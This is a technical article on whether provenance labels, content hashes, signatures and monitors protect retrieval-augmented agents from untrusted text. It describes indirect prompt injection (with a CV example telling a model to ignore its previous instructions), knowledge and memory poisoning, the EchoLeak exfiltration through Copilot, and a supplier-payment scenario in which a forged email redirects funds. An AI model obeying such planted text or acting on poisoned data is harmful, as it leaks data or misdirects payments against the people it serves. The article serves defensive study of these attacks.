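# Provenance labels and content hashes in retrieval-augmented generation: do they stop untrusted content from steering agents?

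## How retrieved text reaches an agent and can mislead it

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a language model outside documents to use when answering a question. A model on its own can draw only on its training data, which stops at some date and leaves out a company's private files. In RAG, a search program finds the passages in a document collection that are closest to the question and adds them to the model's input along with the question. AI agents, which combine a language model with software for taking actions such as sending a message, changing a file or making a payment, get much of their information this way.

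The arrangement has a security weakness because anyone who can write a text that the search program finds can influence what the agent does. One proposed defence attaches a provenance label to each passage, recording its source and the channel by which it arrived. It also stores a content hash, a short value that is computed from the text and changes if any character changes. A separate program monitors how the agent behaves after reading text written by outsiders. The protection this gives depends on how text travels from a document to the model.

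### From a document to the model's context

Before anyone asks a question, software cuts each document into fragments (commonly called chunks), often about a paragraph long. It passes each fragment through an embedding model, a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers. The model is trained to give similar numbers to texts on similar subjects, such as two fragments about invoice terms, even if they share few words. The software stores these lists, called embeddings, in an index.

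When a question arrives, the system computes an embedding for it too and compares it with those in the index. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, write the score of a fragment T for a query Q as

S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T)),

where f_Q and f_T are the embedding models for queries and fragments, and Sim is commonly the cosine similarity or the dot product. Cosine similarity is the dot product of the two lists divided by the product of their lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the query is (0.6, 0.8), a fragment at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 and a fragment at (1, 0) scores 0.6. The system sorts the fragments by score, keeps the k highest (the developer chooses k) and pastes them into the context, which is all the text that the model processes before it produces an answer.

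The formula measures only how closely T resembles the question, not who wrote T or whether T is correct. An outsider who can guess the question can therefore write a passage that scores highly.

Agents add tools, and often memory, to this process. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, divide an agent's tools into retrieval tools, which collect information (search the web, read a file), and execution tools, which change something outside the agent (write a file, send an email, run a command). The output of retrieval tools enters the context just as RAG fragments do. Many agents also store notes and records of past actions in a memory, often as embeddings, and search it in later sessions. An agent can therefore copy a sentence from a search result into its notes and retrieve it weeks later as its own writing. If retrieved text misleads an agent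 with execution tools, the agent may act on it rather than just give a wrong answer, as a chatbot would.

### One stream of tokens

Language models process text as tokens, which are short pieces of words. A model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, the retrieved pages and its own earlier reasoning as "a single continuous stream of tokens" (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026, *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*). Developers insert role tags to mark where the user's message or a tool's output begins and ends, and they train models to give each role a different authority. But Ye and colleagues found that models infer who wrote a passage largely from its style, and tend to rely on style over the tag when the two conflict. A model can therefore give a user's authority to a sentence on a web page that reads like a user's request.

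David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compared prompt injection with SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025). In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which make the database engine treat the input as data whatever it contains. A language model only predicts the next token, so it has no comparable place to enforce the difference between data and instructions. David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever mitigate prompt injection as completely as SQL injection.

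*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models that were then state of the art and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for separating instructions from data. Prompt engineering, prompt optimisation and fine-tuning all failed to produce a model that separated the two reliably and stayed useful. *ASIDE* (2025) attributes part of the problem to the architecture of ordinary models, which use the same internal numbers for a word whether it belongs to an instruction or to data. It proposes rotating the numbers for data so that the two differ from the first layer on. This approach is promising, but even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly could still be misled by false data.

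### An instruction, a false statement, a planted memory

In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in content that the agent will read while doing a task for somebody else. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate with no direct access to the recruiter's system adds hidden text to their CV, telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview.

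Indirect prompt injections are already on the public web. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion URLs, added results from two other search services, and confirmed about 15,300 instances on 11,700 pages. Most were crude, and the most common template was an instruction to return random numbers. Site owners had placed many of them to confuse or detect AI crawlers. The study also ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised such pages. Smaller models given plain text followed the injected instructions most often, at 8%, and the rate fell to around 1% or less when the page kept its structure.

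These figures are a poor guide to what a careful attacker could do, because Khodayari and colleagues searched for known phrasings and so missed anything newly worded. Of the instances they found, 95% came from 54 templates. In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Aim Security demonstrated that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak a company's internal data. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the email got past Microsoft's injection filter because it was phrased as an ordinary request to its human recipient. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, the system retrieved the email along with internal files, and its answer sent confidential data out without anyone clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, before its disclosure in June, and reported no evidence that attackers had used it.

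In knowledge poisoning, the attacker plants a false statement in the collection, rather than an instruction, and waits for someone to ask about it. Lu and colleagues give a harmless example. Greg Wise played Mr. Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*, but a planted passage reports that newly catalogued studio contracts show it was Hugh Grant. RAG is designed to make a model prefer the documents to its own recollection, so a model that answers "Hugh Grant" is working as designed. PoisonedRAG, the founding paper on this attack, used passages written to be both easy to retrieve and likely to push the model towards a chosen answer, usually several per question.

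Lu and colleagues needed only one planted passage. When they tested their own attack on three question sets and four models, attack success rates (the share of attempts that produced the attacker's answer) ranged from 61% to 91%. But the collections were small. For one question set, they indexed fewer than 130 of the original 2.7 million genuine passages, so the planted passage had little competition for a place in the context. The rates may not carry over to a large archive.

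A false statement that misleads an agent can be as short as a number. Kim and colleagues list "malicious data injection" separately from prompt injection, and one of their examples is an attacker-supplied value for a sensitive financial parameter. A filter that looks for commands would miss this value because it contains no command.

Memory poisoning puts an instruction or a false statement in the agent's own memory, and the agent retrieves it in a later session. For example, a recipe site's "Summarize with AI" button might link to a ready-made prompt that asks the assistant to summarize the page and remember the site as a trusted source on cooking. The assistant may then favour the site from then on. Two early research attacks, AgentPoison and MINJA, planted records in agents' memories that affected later retrieval, planning or actions. Published surveys differ on how much access the attacker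 needs. Kim and colleagues class memory poisoning under adversaries who are already inside the system, but in the recipe example a link is enough.

Microsoft (2026) reported similar real cases in February. Over 60 days, its researchers found 50 different prompts of this sort in emailed links from 31 companies, all of them real businesses promoting themselves. Microsoft counted attempts, and noted that the prompts' effect varied between assistants and over time.

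There is little evidence of anything worse, and none of the following accounts documents a completed theft through a poisoned agent memory. In June, Microsoft (2026) described a more dangerous version, in which a shared document leads an assistant days later to store an attacker's text and leak the user's schedule, but it labelled the scenario hypothetical and credited the underlying cases to researchers who had reported flaws. The 2,614 attack sequences in Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories* were simulations. According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, one security firm claims to have caught a live attack on a customer's machine and stopped it before it did meaningful damage, but that attack used an instruction file in a downloads folder, not the agent's memory. In November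 2026, O'Flaherty (2026), in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, still described memory poisoning as something researchers were warning about.

### A supplier-payment agent

Consider an agent that pays a company's suppliers. An invoice comes in from a paper supplier, and the agent gathers four items before it pays:

- (A) the company's internal finance policy, under which an employee must confirm any change of bank details by telephone;
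- (B) the supplier register, with the account number on file;
- (C) an emailed document, apparently from the supplier, with new bank details;
- (D) a note that the agent wrote itself last month: "Supplier has changed banks, new details confirmed."

All four enter the same context. If C contains an instruction to skip the telephone call, it is an indirect prompt injection. If it contains only a wrong account number, it works like knowledge poisoning. If the agent wrote "confirmed" in D after reading an earlier email like C, and no telephone call was made, an attacker has poisoned the agent's memory.

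To judge the four items, we need to distinguish four properties that people often confuse. A text is authentic if it comes from the source it names. It is unaltered if it is the same, character for character, as when somebody recorded it. It is trusted if the system ranks its source or channel highly, which is a decision by the people who run the system rather than a fact about the text. It is true if it describes things as they are.

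Each of these properties can hold without the others. A thief who has taken over the supplier's mailbox can send C from the right address, and it will arrive unaltered but still be false. The register is trusted and perhaps nobody has changed it for two years, but if the supplier really has moved to another bank, B is out of date and C, from the untrusted channel, is true. Microsoft similarly notes in its June guidance that a memory entry that was safe to store can become stale or misleading. D is authentic, since the agent wrote it, and unaltered, and a designer could easily decide to trust an agent's own notes, but its content may come entirely from a stranger's email.

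Microsoft noted in its February report that many of the promoted sites had comment sections, so an assistant that has learned to treat a site as authoritative may also trust whatever visitors post there.

### What "stop" can mean

A defence said to stop these attacks may keep the content out of the context, block the harmful action, or detect the effect afterwards. Keeping C out of the payment agent's context protects the agent from C, but it also hides every genuine change of bank details, so a supplier whose details have changed goes unpaid. If the defence blocks the action instead, the agent can still read C and draft the payment, but a check outside the model holds the money until a person has telephoned. Detection finds the unusual payment in the logs, possibly after the money has gone.

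David C puts most weight on the second. He advises designers to rely more on deterministic safeguards that constrain what the system can do than on keeping malicious text away from the model, because an attacker can rephrase a forbidden sentence in endless ways. He repeats a rule from a public exchange between programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. Under this rule, an agent that had read C would have no more power over the company's account than a stranger with an email address. He also recommends logging, since attackers usually need several tries and the failed ones leave traces. He warns against any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection outright.

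The defence by label, hash and monitor attempts some of all three. When a fragment enters the collection, a program outside the model records its source, channel and trust level, and stores its hash. At retrieval, the program hashes the text again to check that nobody has changed it since. The label can then be used to filter or rank fragments, to inform the model, or to hold back a payment that depends on C. A monitor compares what the agent does before and after reading untrusted content. If nobody edits the four items after they are stored, they all pass the hash check, including C. The defence therefore depends mostly on the labels, and above all on whether D's label still shows that it came from the email. Researchers have given this part of the problem little attention so far. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies 135 studies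 published up to April 2026. Of 64 papers on attacks, 42 began by poisoning the collection, while only four of the 56 papers on defences worked mainly on the collection's integrity and provenance.

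## Recording where each fragment came from and how far to trust it

A program has to write the provenance label at ingestion, when a fragment enters the collection, because the text itself will not reliably show later how the fragment got there.

### The record, field by field

The record starts with an identifier for the fragment and a pointer to its parent document. With the pointer, an administrator who discovers one poisoned paragraph can find and withdraw everything else from the same file. *ReqGenX* (2026) describes a system that breaks old software specifications into separate requirements. The system stores each fragment with the document's identifier, the source file, and the section's label, identifier and title.

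The source field gives the text's stated origin, such as a web address or a sender. The arrival channel is how the text reached the system, such as through the mail server or a database connection. An outsider can often choose the stated source, since anyone can put a supplier's name at the top of a letter, but the receiving software records the channel directly. The authenticated author is the account whose identity was verified when it wrote the text, and the field stays empty if there was no such account.

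The time comes from the system's own clock so that, after a break-in, an administrator can find everything that arrived while the attacker had access. The trust level ranks the channel and author. The last field holds the hash.

For the supplier-payment agent, the four records might look like this (the names, dates and hashes are invented):

| Field | A: finance policy | B: supplier register | C: new bank details | D: agent's note |
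|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment identifier | POL-12/3 | REG-880/1 | EML-5521/2 | MEM-304/1 |
| Parent document | Payments policy, version 4 | Paper supplier's entry | Attachment to an email | Agent's notes for September |
| Source | Finance department | Accounts department | Paper supplier (claimed) | Payment agent |
| Arrival channel | Policy site, staff login | Accounts database | Incoming email | Agent's own memory |
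| Authenticated author | Head of finance | Accounts clerk | None | Payment agent |
| Time | 12 January 2026 | 14 August 2024 | 5 October 2026 | 8 September 2026 |
| Trust level | Trusted | Trusted | Untrusted | Agent, or untrusted if the link to the earlier email survives |
| Hash | 7be1… | 03fa… | c95d… | 41a8… |

D has two possible levels because a system that considers only the last writer gives D the agent's level, regardless of what the agent read before writing it.

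A program outside the model has to fill in these fields. Otherwise an injected instruction could lead the agent to record the attacker's text as trusted. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) proposes a design in which only hooks in the code that creates an item can write its source tag.

Commercial retrieval services record less than this. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and found that all four offer source links or citations but none offers cryptographic provenance for the collection. The model generates the citations, so they cannot replace a record made at ingestion. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in research systems. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, their review of 71 works on tracing what agents do, found little reporting of tamper-resistant records.

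### Why the channel sets the trust level

*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) describes Aegis, an open-source agent memory system that Karunanidhi's company develops. Aegis assigns each piece of text a trust level by its source, regardless of its content. It ranks user messages and system configuration as internal or privileged, and tool output, web pages and text from other agents as untrusted.

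The attacker writes the content, so any rule that bases trust on the content gives the attacker a way to gain it. For example, the attacker can easily add "[Bank-confirmed]" to C. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, tested this kind of forgery on eight models, with an attacker who knew how the defence worked. Undefended agents carried out the attacker's action in 22.2% of trials. When a language model judged whether each memory looked malicious, the rate was still 12.9%. It fell to zero when permission to act depended on the recorded origin, though Louck was testing his own system and assumed that the origins were correct.

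A plain false statement is even harder to detect from its text. One of the memories that Karunanidhi planted listed 15 Spotify playlists for a user who had 20. Aegis's content screening caught 83% of indirect prompt injections in a separate test but rejected none of 360 such memories. Rejecting the playlist figure would have required access to the user's actual playlist count.

Some guidance nevertheless bases the trust score partly on content. RAND's *Data Provenance*, a guide page that relies largely on vendors' material, lists citation counts, institutional affiliation and topical match among the possible signals of trustworthiness. These may help to sort good sources from poor ones when nobody is attacking, but poisoners aim for topical match. For that reason, *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a layered defence for RAG, gives retrieval relevance the smallest weight in its trust score.

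Because the level is set by channel, a program can label a million emails without understanding them or judging whether they are true. For the same reason, the label cannot separate an honest web page from a malicious one. If the supplier really has changed banks, its letter gets the same level as a thief's. Similarly, *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a defence for robots controlled by language models, labels a destination that the robot reads through its camera as "camera", however clear and reasonable the text looks.

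### The levels in use, and who may raise them

Louck's system has three levels: untrusted, agent and trusted. Aegis has five, which run from untrusted through unknown, internal and privileged to system. (Karunanidhi calls the hierarchy "four-tier" but lists five values.)

GitHub uses another ordering in its Agentic Workflows, which run AI agents on software projects:

merged > approved > unapproved > none > blocked.

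GitHub's integrity filtering assigns content one of five trust levels. "Merged" covers code that the project has accepted into its main branch, whoever wrote it. "Approved" covers text by the project's owners, members and collaborators, and "unapproved" covers text by other contributors. Users with no history on the project get "none", and accounts the maintainers have banned get "blocked". The maintainers choose a minimum level, and a gateway removes everything below it before the agent sees it. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that the company added these levels to its content filters because attackers keep learning to rephrase their payloads.

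An ordering is useless if writers can pick their own place in it. In Aegis, a writer may declare a level up to its own and no higher, so that

level of the stored text ≤ level of the writer.

A program with internal trust can mark the forum posts it imports as untrusted, and a careful developer would have it do so. A web tool with untrusted status cannot mark its output as internal.

Someone else therefore has to raise the level. On GitHub, a maintainer can do this for an outsider's bug report by adding a designated label, or by giving it a thumbs-up if the project has enabled that option. By default, the thumbs-up counts only if the person giving it is at "approved" or above. A disapproving reaction from a qualified maintainer overrides the endorsement. Automating this process is harder. *Causality Laundering* (2026) treats it as an open problem because the program that raises a value's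 level must itself be outside the model and resistant to manipulation.

### Biba's integrity ordering

These rules descend from military computing. K. J. Biba set them out in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), written for the US Air Force. Security rules at the time dealt mainly with who could read secrets, and Biba wanted matching rules for who could corrupt data. He gave an integrity level, il, to every subject (an active program) and every object (a file or other store of data). His strict policy has three rules:

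- a subject s may read an object o only if il(s) ≤ il(o);
- s may modify o only if il(o) ≤ il(s);
- s may call on another subject t only if il(t) ≤ il(s).

If a program s reads o₁ and then writes o₂, the first two rules give il(o₂) ≤ il(s) ≤ il(o₁), so the text can move to an equal or lower integrity level but never to a higher one. The same holds for a chain of any length. Aegis's rule for writers is Biba's second rule applied to memory.

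Under the strict policy, a payment agent at the trusted level could not read C at all, and GitHub's minimum works much like this. Biba also described a "low-water mark" policy, which allows the reading but lowers the reader:

new il(s) = min(il(s), il(o)).

The agent could then read C, but its level would drop to untrusted and it could no longer change the supplier register. This is close to the rule on dropping privileges that David C repeats. Biba found the policy awkward in practice because a program's level only falls, and restoring it means restarting the program. An agent that reads email all day would be untrusted for most of the day. A third policy let programs read anything but required them to validate it themselves, which is roughly how an agent without labels operates today.

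Agent systems use Biba's ordering but assign levels on a different basis. Biba ranked an object by how much its sabotage could damage national security. Aegis and Louck's system rank a fragment by its source, so a note from the head of finance ranks above a stranger's warning even if the warning is far more important.

### Where the assignment goes wrong

Many documents have more than one author. Suppose policy A is on an internal wiki that contractors can edit, and a contractor adds a sentence saying that changes requested by email don't require the telephone call. If the system labels the page by its owner, the new sentence becomes trusted company policy. Labelling the page by its least trusted editor is safer, but then a contractor who corrects a typo lowers the whole policy to the contractor's level. Email threads have the same problem, because an employee who forwards C becomes the sender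 of a message whose important part came from outside the company.

A label on the channel alone is too coarse for such cases. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* tags each item with its channel, the principal (the person or program behind it) and the device. The owner then sets trust for pairs of principal and device, because a messaging channel the owner uses may also carry messages from contacts the owner does not trust. GitHub similarly labels each comment in a discussion according to its author.

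Trusted connectors cause problems when they import outside text. GitHub ranks every item in a private repository as approved. If a company turned each customer-support email into an issue in a private repository, a stranger's complaint would get the same rank as a colleague's comment. Aegis avoids this by treating all tool output as untrusted, but it risks distrusting reliable text.

That mistake can make a system much less useful, even without an attacker. When Karunanidhi marked the memories that held the answers as untrusted, ranking by trust cut accuracy from 86% to 4%. On GitHub, a strict minimum trust level can hide a newcomer's accurate bug report, although the gateway logs each removal so that maintainers can see what was hidden and adjust the setting.

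A compromised channel is worse, because the label gives the attacker's text extra authority. GitHub Next acknowledges that if someone takes over a maintainer's account, the system will still label the intruder's comments "approved". Before a value from an untrusted source can drive an action, Louck requires either two independent trusted principals, such as an internal registry and a bank's confirmation service, or a fresh authorisation from the user for that particular action. In his tests on three models, compromising one principal let no attacks through, but compromising two independent ones let 67% through. Compromising two services from the same provider was just as effective unless the system recognised the connection and counted them as one.

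### One label per document, fragment or token

Finer labels would solve some of these problems. Biba observed that a mechanism that controls access to whole files cannot enforce a policy about parts of a file. A collection of 10,000 documents, each cut into 20 fragments of 400 tokens, needs 10,000 labels at the document level, 200,000 at the fragment level and 80 million at the token level. Storing them is easy, since even 80 million one-byte labels fit into 80 megabytes. Determining the right label for each piece and keeping it attached is harder.

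Labeling a whole document takes only one decision per file, which works for a policy with a single author but not for the wiki page. Labeling each fragment fits how RAG already works. The system in *Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications* (2026) stores a source type (official website, curated FAQ or community forum) and a web address with each fragment's embedding, and uses both to filter and rank results. But copying a document's label onto every fragment doesn't help when the document has several authors. The software has to know who wrote each part, and either split the text where the author changes or give a mixed fragment the trust level of its least trusted author.

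For structured data, a useful intermediate step is to label each field. The supplier register might hold an account number that a clerk typed and a comment that the supplier entered through a web form. AuthGuard-R lists which sources may set each field of a robot's mission, which is stricter than one trust score for the whole prompt. A payment agent could accept an invoice number from an email but an account number only from the register. However, somebody has to supply the settings for each field. *Causality Laundering* points out that if every field inherits its parent's level, field labels protect no better than one label for the whole object.

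Token labels could in principle separate two authors within a sentence, but only if the software that edits, cuts and assembles text preserved the authorship of each word. Few document formats record authorship at that level. The rotation that ASIDE applies to data is in effect a token label with two values, instruction or data. It gives the model a signal but does not identify an author.

### The assumption that labels start out correct

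Researchers who test labels mostly assume that the system assigns each one correctly. Louck states this assumption formally, and all his guarantees depend on it. Karunanidhi also makes it, and does not study attackers who obtain a higher level or connectors that systematically mislabel content. Neither measured how often deployed systems assign wrong labels, so their results show what correct labels can achieve, but not what a company should expect when it installs them.

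TriShieldRAG's trust score gives the source a weight of 0.45, so a document labelled as coming from a curated source scores at least 0.45, however badly it does on everything else. The system drops documents that score below 0.35. TriShieldRAG presents this as a guarantee that correctly labelled clean documents pass the filter, but a poisoned document with a clean label always passes too.

Making labels correct starts with authenticating the channel, which means checking who is at the other end without relying on the message itself. Louck names three ways to do this for tools. In mutual TLS, both machines prove their identity with certificates before exchanging data. An audience-bound OAuth token is a credential that only one named service will accept. A tool can also sign each response with a secret key. The monitor can then raise an alarm if a principal's claimed origin stops matching its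 authenticated identity.

The company can protect its connection to the supplier register in any of these ways, but its public mailbox has to accept messages from strangers, and a thief may control the supplier's real address. C should therefore stay untrusted, whoever appears to have sent it.

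## What hashes and signatures prove when a fragment is retrieved

A fragment can keep a correct label after somebody has changed its text. An intruder who gets into the company's document store could rewrite the supplier register and leave its label, "accounts database, trusted", unchanged. The content hash exposes the change because it ties the label to one exact sequence of characters.

### The check, step by step

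SHA-256, the most common cryptographic hash function, turns text of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. Computing it for a fragment takes microseconds, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different texts with the same hash. Capitalizing the first letter of "hello" changes the start of its hash from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3.

A program outside the model runs the check:

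1. It normalises the text, because the same visible text can have several encodings. An "é" may be one character or an "e" followed by an accent, and Windows and Linux mark the end of a line differently.
2. It hashes the normalised text at ingestion.
3. It stores the hash with the fragment's identifier and version.
4. When the search selects the fragment, it normalises and hashes the text again.
5. It compares the new hash with the stored one.
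6. If they match, it passes the fragment to the model. If they differ, it rejects the fragment or raises an alert.

Careless normalisation can defeat the check. If the program strips invisible characters before hashing but gives the model the original text, an attacker can add instructions in invisible characters without changing the hash. The model should therefore receive exactly the text that the program hashed. *RAGtrap* (Kapelinski and Kreutz, 2026) hashes the exact bytes of each fragment without normalising them, which avoids the problem but makes the check fail on harmless differences.

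Rejecting changed fragments also lets anyone who can alter one character of a document hide it from the agent. If policy A were rejected, the agent would no longer receive the rule about telephoning. A payment agent should therefore stop and alert someone when A or B fails the check, instead of continuing with whatever is left.

### One digit in the supplier register

Suppose B contains the account number 20481176 and the intruder changes the last digit to 9. About half of the 256 bits in the hash change. The new hash, something like b81c… (also invented), doesn't match the expected 03fa…, so the check fails.

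Altering a figure in a passage barely changes its embedding. In *RAGShield*, Patil (2026) changed a tax deduction from $15,000 to $65,000, and the two versions of the passage had a cosine similarity of 0.9998. Across 174 altered pairs, made from 12 passages in the style of government guidance, the average similarity was 0.9989 with one embedding model and 0.9979 with another. A filter that flagged passages with a similarity to the original below 0.95 would have caught none of them. Large changes did not move the embedding further than small ones.

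Patil explains this by how many embedding models work. They compute a list of numbers hᵢ for each of a text's n tokens and then average the lists:

E(d) = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n.

If a new figure changes t of these lists, each by at most M, the average moves by at most

(t / n) × M.

For two tokens in a fragment of 400, that is half a percent of M, whether the figure rose by $1 or $50,000. The proof does not quite hold for current models, because each token's numbers also depend on the tokens around it, so one new digit can shift all n lists slightly. The measurements are better evidence than the theorem. Research on how embeddings represent numbers dates to at least 2019, and *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) extended it to large modern embedding models.

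The altered register entry will therefore be retrieved for the same questions as the genuine one, with almost the same score. A defence that looks for unusual embeddings will probably miss it, but a hash check will easily detect the change if the intruder could not also change the stored hash.

### Where to keep the hash

A natural design is to store the hash in a metadata field beside the text. This catches disk errors and careless edits, but not an intruder with write access to the database. Anyone can compute a SHA-256 hash without a secret key, so the intruder can change an account number in the text, compute the new hash and overwrite the old one. The intruder could also add a new fragment with a matching hash.

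One remedy is a manifest, a separate list of the documents or fragments admitted to the collection, with their hashes. The retrieval program can read the manifest, but only the admission process can write to it. The intruder then has to break into two systems, and a new fragment fails the check because it is not on the list. The manifest has to link each hash to an identifier. Otherwise the intruder could overwrite B with a copy of another admitted text, whose hash is also on the list. A manifest of approved documents was the most effective measure in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), a study of questions about UK building rules.

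A keyed hash, usually an HMAC, mixes a secret key into the computation. An intruder can read the text and its stored hash but cannot produce a valid hash for new text without the key. *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a system that computes an HMAC over each public entry's text and embedding together, checks it when a user's session is set up, and rolls back any entry that fails. The program that checks the hashes needs the same key, so anyone who takes over that program can forge entries.

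A digital signature removes the need for a shared secret. The signer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key, which cannot be used to sign. On a desktop computer, Kapelinski and Kreutz found that signing a record with Ed25519, a common signature scheme, took 55.7 microseconds, compared with 29.0 for an HMAC. They also warn that a valid signature on a record does not prove that the record belongs to the fragment beside it. If somebody attaches B's record to another text, the signature still verifies, and only hashing the text again reveals the swap.

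A Merkle tree protects a large collection with a single value. In the supplier example, the program hashes the four items, then hashes the results in pairs:

h_AB = H(h_A ‖ h_B), h_CD = H(h_C ‖ h_D), root = H(h_AB ‖ h_CD),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two values end to end. As *VeriX-Anon* (2026) explains, a change to any leaf changes every hash on the path to the root, so it is enough to sign or protect the root. To check B, the program needs only B itself, h_A, h_CD and the root. For 200,000 fragments, this proof takes 18 hashes, or 576 bytes.

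A hash chain suits records that arrive in order, such as an agent's notes or actions. Each value includes the one before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ recordₙ).

Editing or deleting an early record in a hash chain changes all the later hashes. An intruder who controls the whole file can still recompute the chain from the edited record onwards, or cut off its end, so somebody has to sign the latest hash or keep a copy of it elsewhere. *VCT* (2026), a system for verifiable chatbot transcripts, keeps each branch of a conversation as a hash chain and puts the last hash of each branch in a Merkle tree. If a user regenerates an answer, the system adds a branch and keeps the old one. Logs of this kind can also give a monitor a history that an intruder cannot rewrite without detection.

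None of these methods shows by itself that a text is current. An intruder could restore the entry that the clerk replaced in August 2024, along with its genuine signature. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (2026) tested this on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small computer that received its documents in signed packs. A verifier that checked only signatures and hashes accepted an older pack, an expired one and one signed with a revoked key. A layered verifier, which also checked sequence numbers, expiry dates and revoked keys, rejected all three. Each verifier took about 4.5 milliseconds to check a valid pack, so the extra checks added almost no time.

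### Models from software and media

*VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) takes four existing schemes as models for provenance in retrieval systems. Sigstore attaches a signature to a published program, using short-lived certificates and a transparency log. The in-toto framework adds a signed statement for each step that produced the program, and SLSA defines levels of assurance for the process. The C2PA standard links an image, video or audio file to its capture device and editing history through a chain of signed manifests. A retrieval system could adapt in-toto by signing separate statements for loading a document, splitting it and computing its embeddings, so that an investigator could see at which step the text changed.

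Until these schemes are widely adopted, a missing signature is weak grounds for distrust. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) sampled packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, and found signed provenance on 51.4% of popular packages and 25.9% of random ones. Across its samples, 188 packages had published at least one stable release with signed provenance, and 19 of them later published a stable release without it. Rejecting everything unsigned would exclude a lot of legitimate software, and probably an even larger share of the documents that companies want their agents to read.

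According to Kapelinski and Kreutz, the first version of *RAGShield*, dated 1 April 2026, attached signed statements of origin to documents at ingestion, gave trusted sources more weight in retrieval and flagged contradictions between sources. It reported an attack success rate of 0% across five types of attacker, but 17.5% for an insider who edited a document in place. Kapelinski and Kreutz found no published code with which to check these figures. The current version keeps signed admission as a first layer but concentrates on false numbers, and it contains the embedding measurements above.

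### Signing an agent's prompts and history

An agent also writes instructions for itself. For example, when asked to pay this month's invoices, it may tell a search tool to find the supplier's account number. In *Protecting Context and Prompts*, Rajagopalan and Rao (2026) sign every derived instruction. The signed object contains the instruction's text, an identifier, a link to its parent instruction and a policy that lists what the instruction may and may not touch. It also contains the user's original request, so a later check can measure how far the agent has drifted from it. A derived instruction can only add restrictions to its parent's policy, so if the user's request does not permit changes to the supplier register, no instruction derived from it can permit them.

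Their "authenticated context" protects the agent's working history with a hash chain:

Hₙ₊₁ = SHA256(Hₙ ‖ signature of the request ‖ result).

Only the user or agent who owns a history may add to it. A sequence number increases with every step, so the system rejects old signed requests that are resent. An intruder who inserts "User has admin role" between two recorded steps breaks the chain.

However, the chain accepts the same sentence if it arrives in the result of an authorised request. If the agent is allowed to read email and opens C, the mail tool signs C and the chain records it. The policy attached to the instructions then limits the damage, because it can block an action whatever the agent has read. Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge that somebody has to write this policy correctly.

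They claim 100% detection across six categories of attack, with no false positives and 1.8% overhead. They list one representative attack per category and promise the full evaluation after acceptance. They call the six categories exhaustive without proving it. The implementation builds on a platform from Rajagopalan's company. The detection rate is therefore weak evidence about attacks they did not choose, although the hash chain and the inheritance rule can be judged on their logic.

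### False at admission, with a valid signature

Text that was false when it arrived, like C, still passes the hash check. An attacker can also time a false edit so that the system records it. Kapelinski and Kreutz cite a demonstration on training data in which the attacker edits a Wikipedia page shortly before a scheduled snapshot. The snapshot keeps the edit even if volunteers remove it from the live page an hour later.

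When an agent opens a live web page for the first time, the program has no earlier hash to check the page against. It can hash the page on arrival so that it can later prove what the agent read. On a second visit, the hash will often differ for innocent reasons, such as a new date or advertisement. A publisher's signature would help show who wrote the page, if the publisher signed its pages and the agent knew the right key.

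Signing does not help against a dishonest signer either. Patil states this as a proposition. Let D be any defence that verifies signatures but does not examine what the documents claim. Then there is an insider A, with valid credentials, for whom

ASR(A, D) = ASR(A, no defence),

where ASR is the attack success rate. The proof is short. The insider holds a valid private key, takes a document d, changes a number in it to get d′, and signs d′. The defence verifies the signature, finds it valid and admits d′, just as it would have done with no defence in place.

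This is nearly true by definition, since the insider is assumed to be someone whose signature the system accepts, but it shows that a longer key or a better hash function would not help. In the Raspberry Pi experiment, both verifiers accepted a poisoned pack signed with the publisher's current key. The planted passages took up an average of 2.9 of the 3 places in the context, and correct answers on the targeted questions fell from 30 out of 30 to none.

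A company can make the insider's task harder by requiring more than one signature. *Signed but Steerable* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) describes packs in which the holder of one key may add text, but changing or deleting existing text requires signatures from several editors. A clerk acting alone could not alter B. The clerk could still add a second entry that contradicts it, but the signature on that entry would at least show whose key to investigate.

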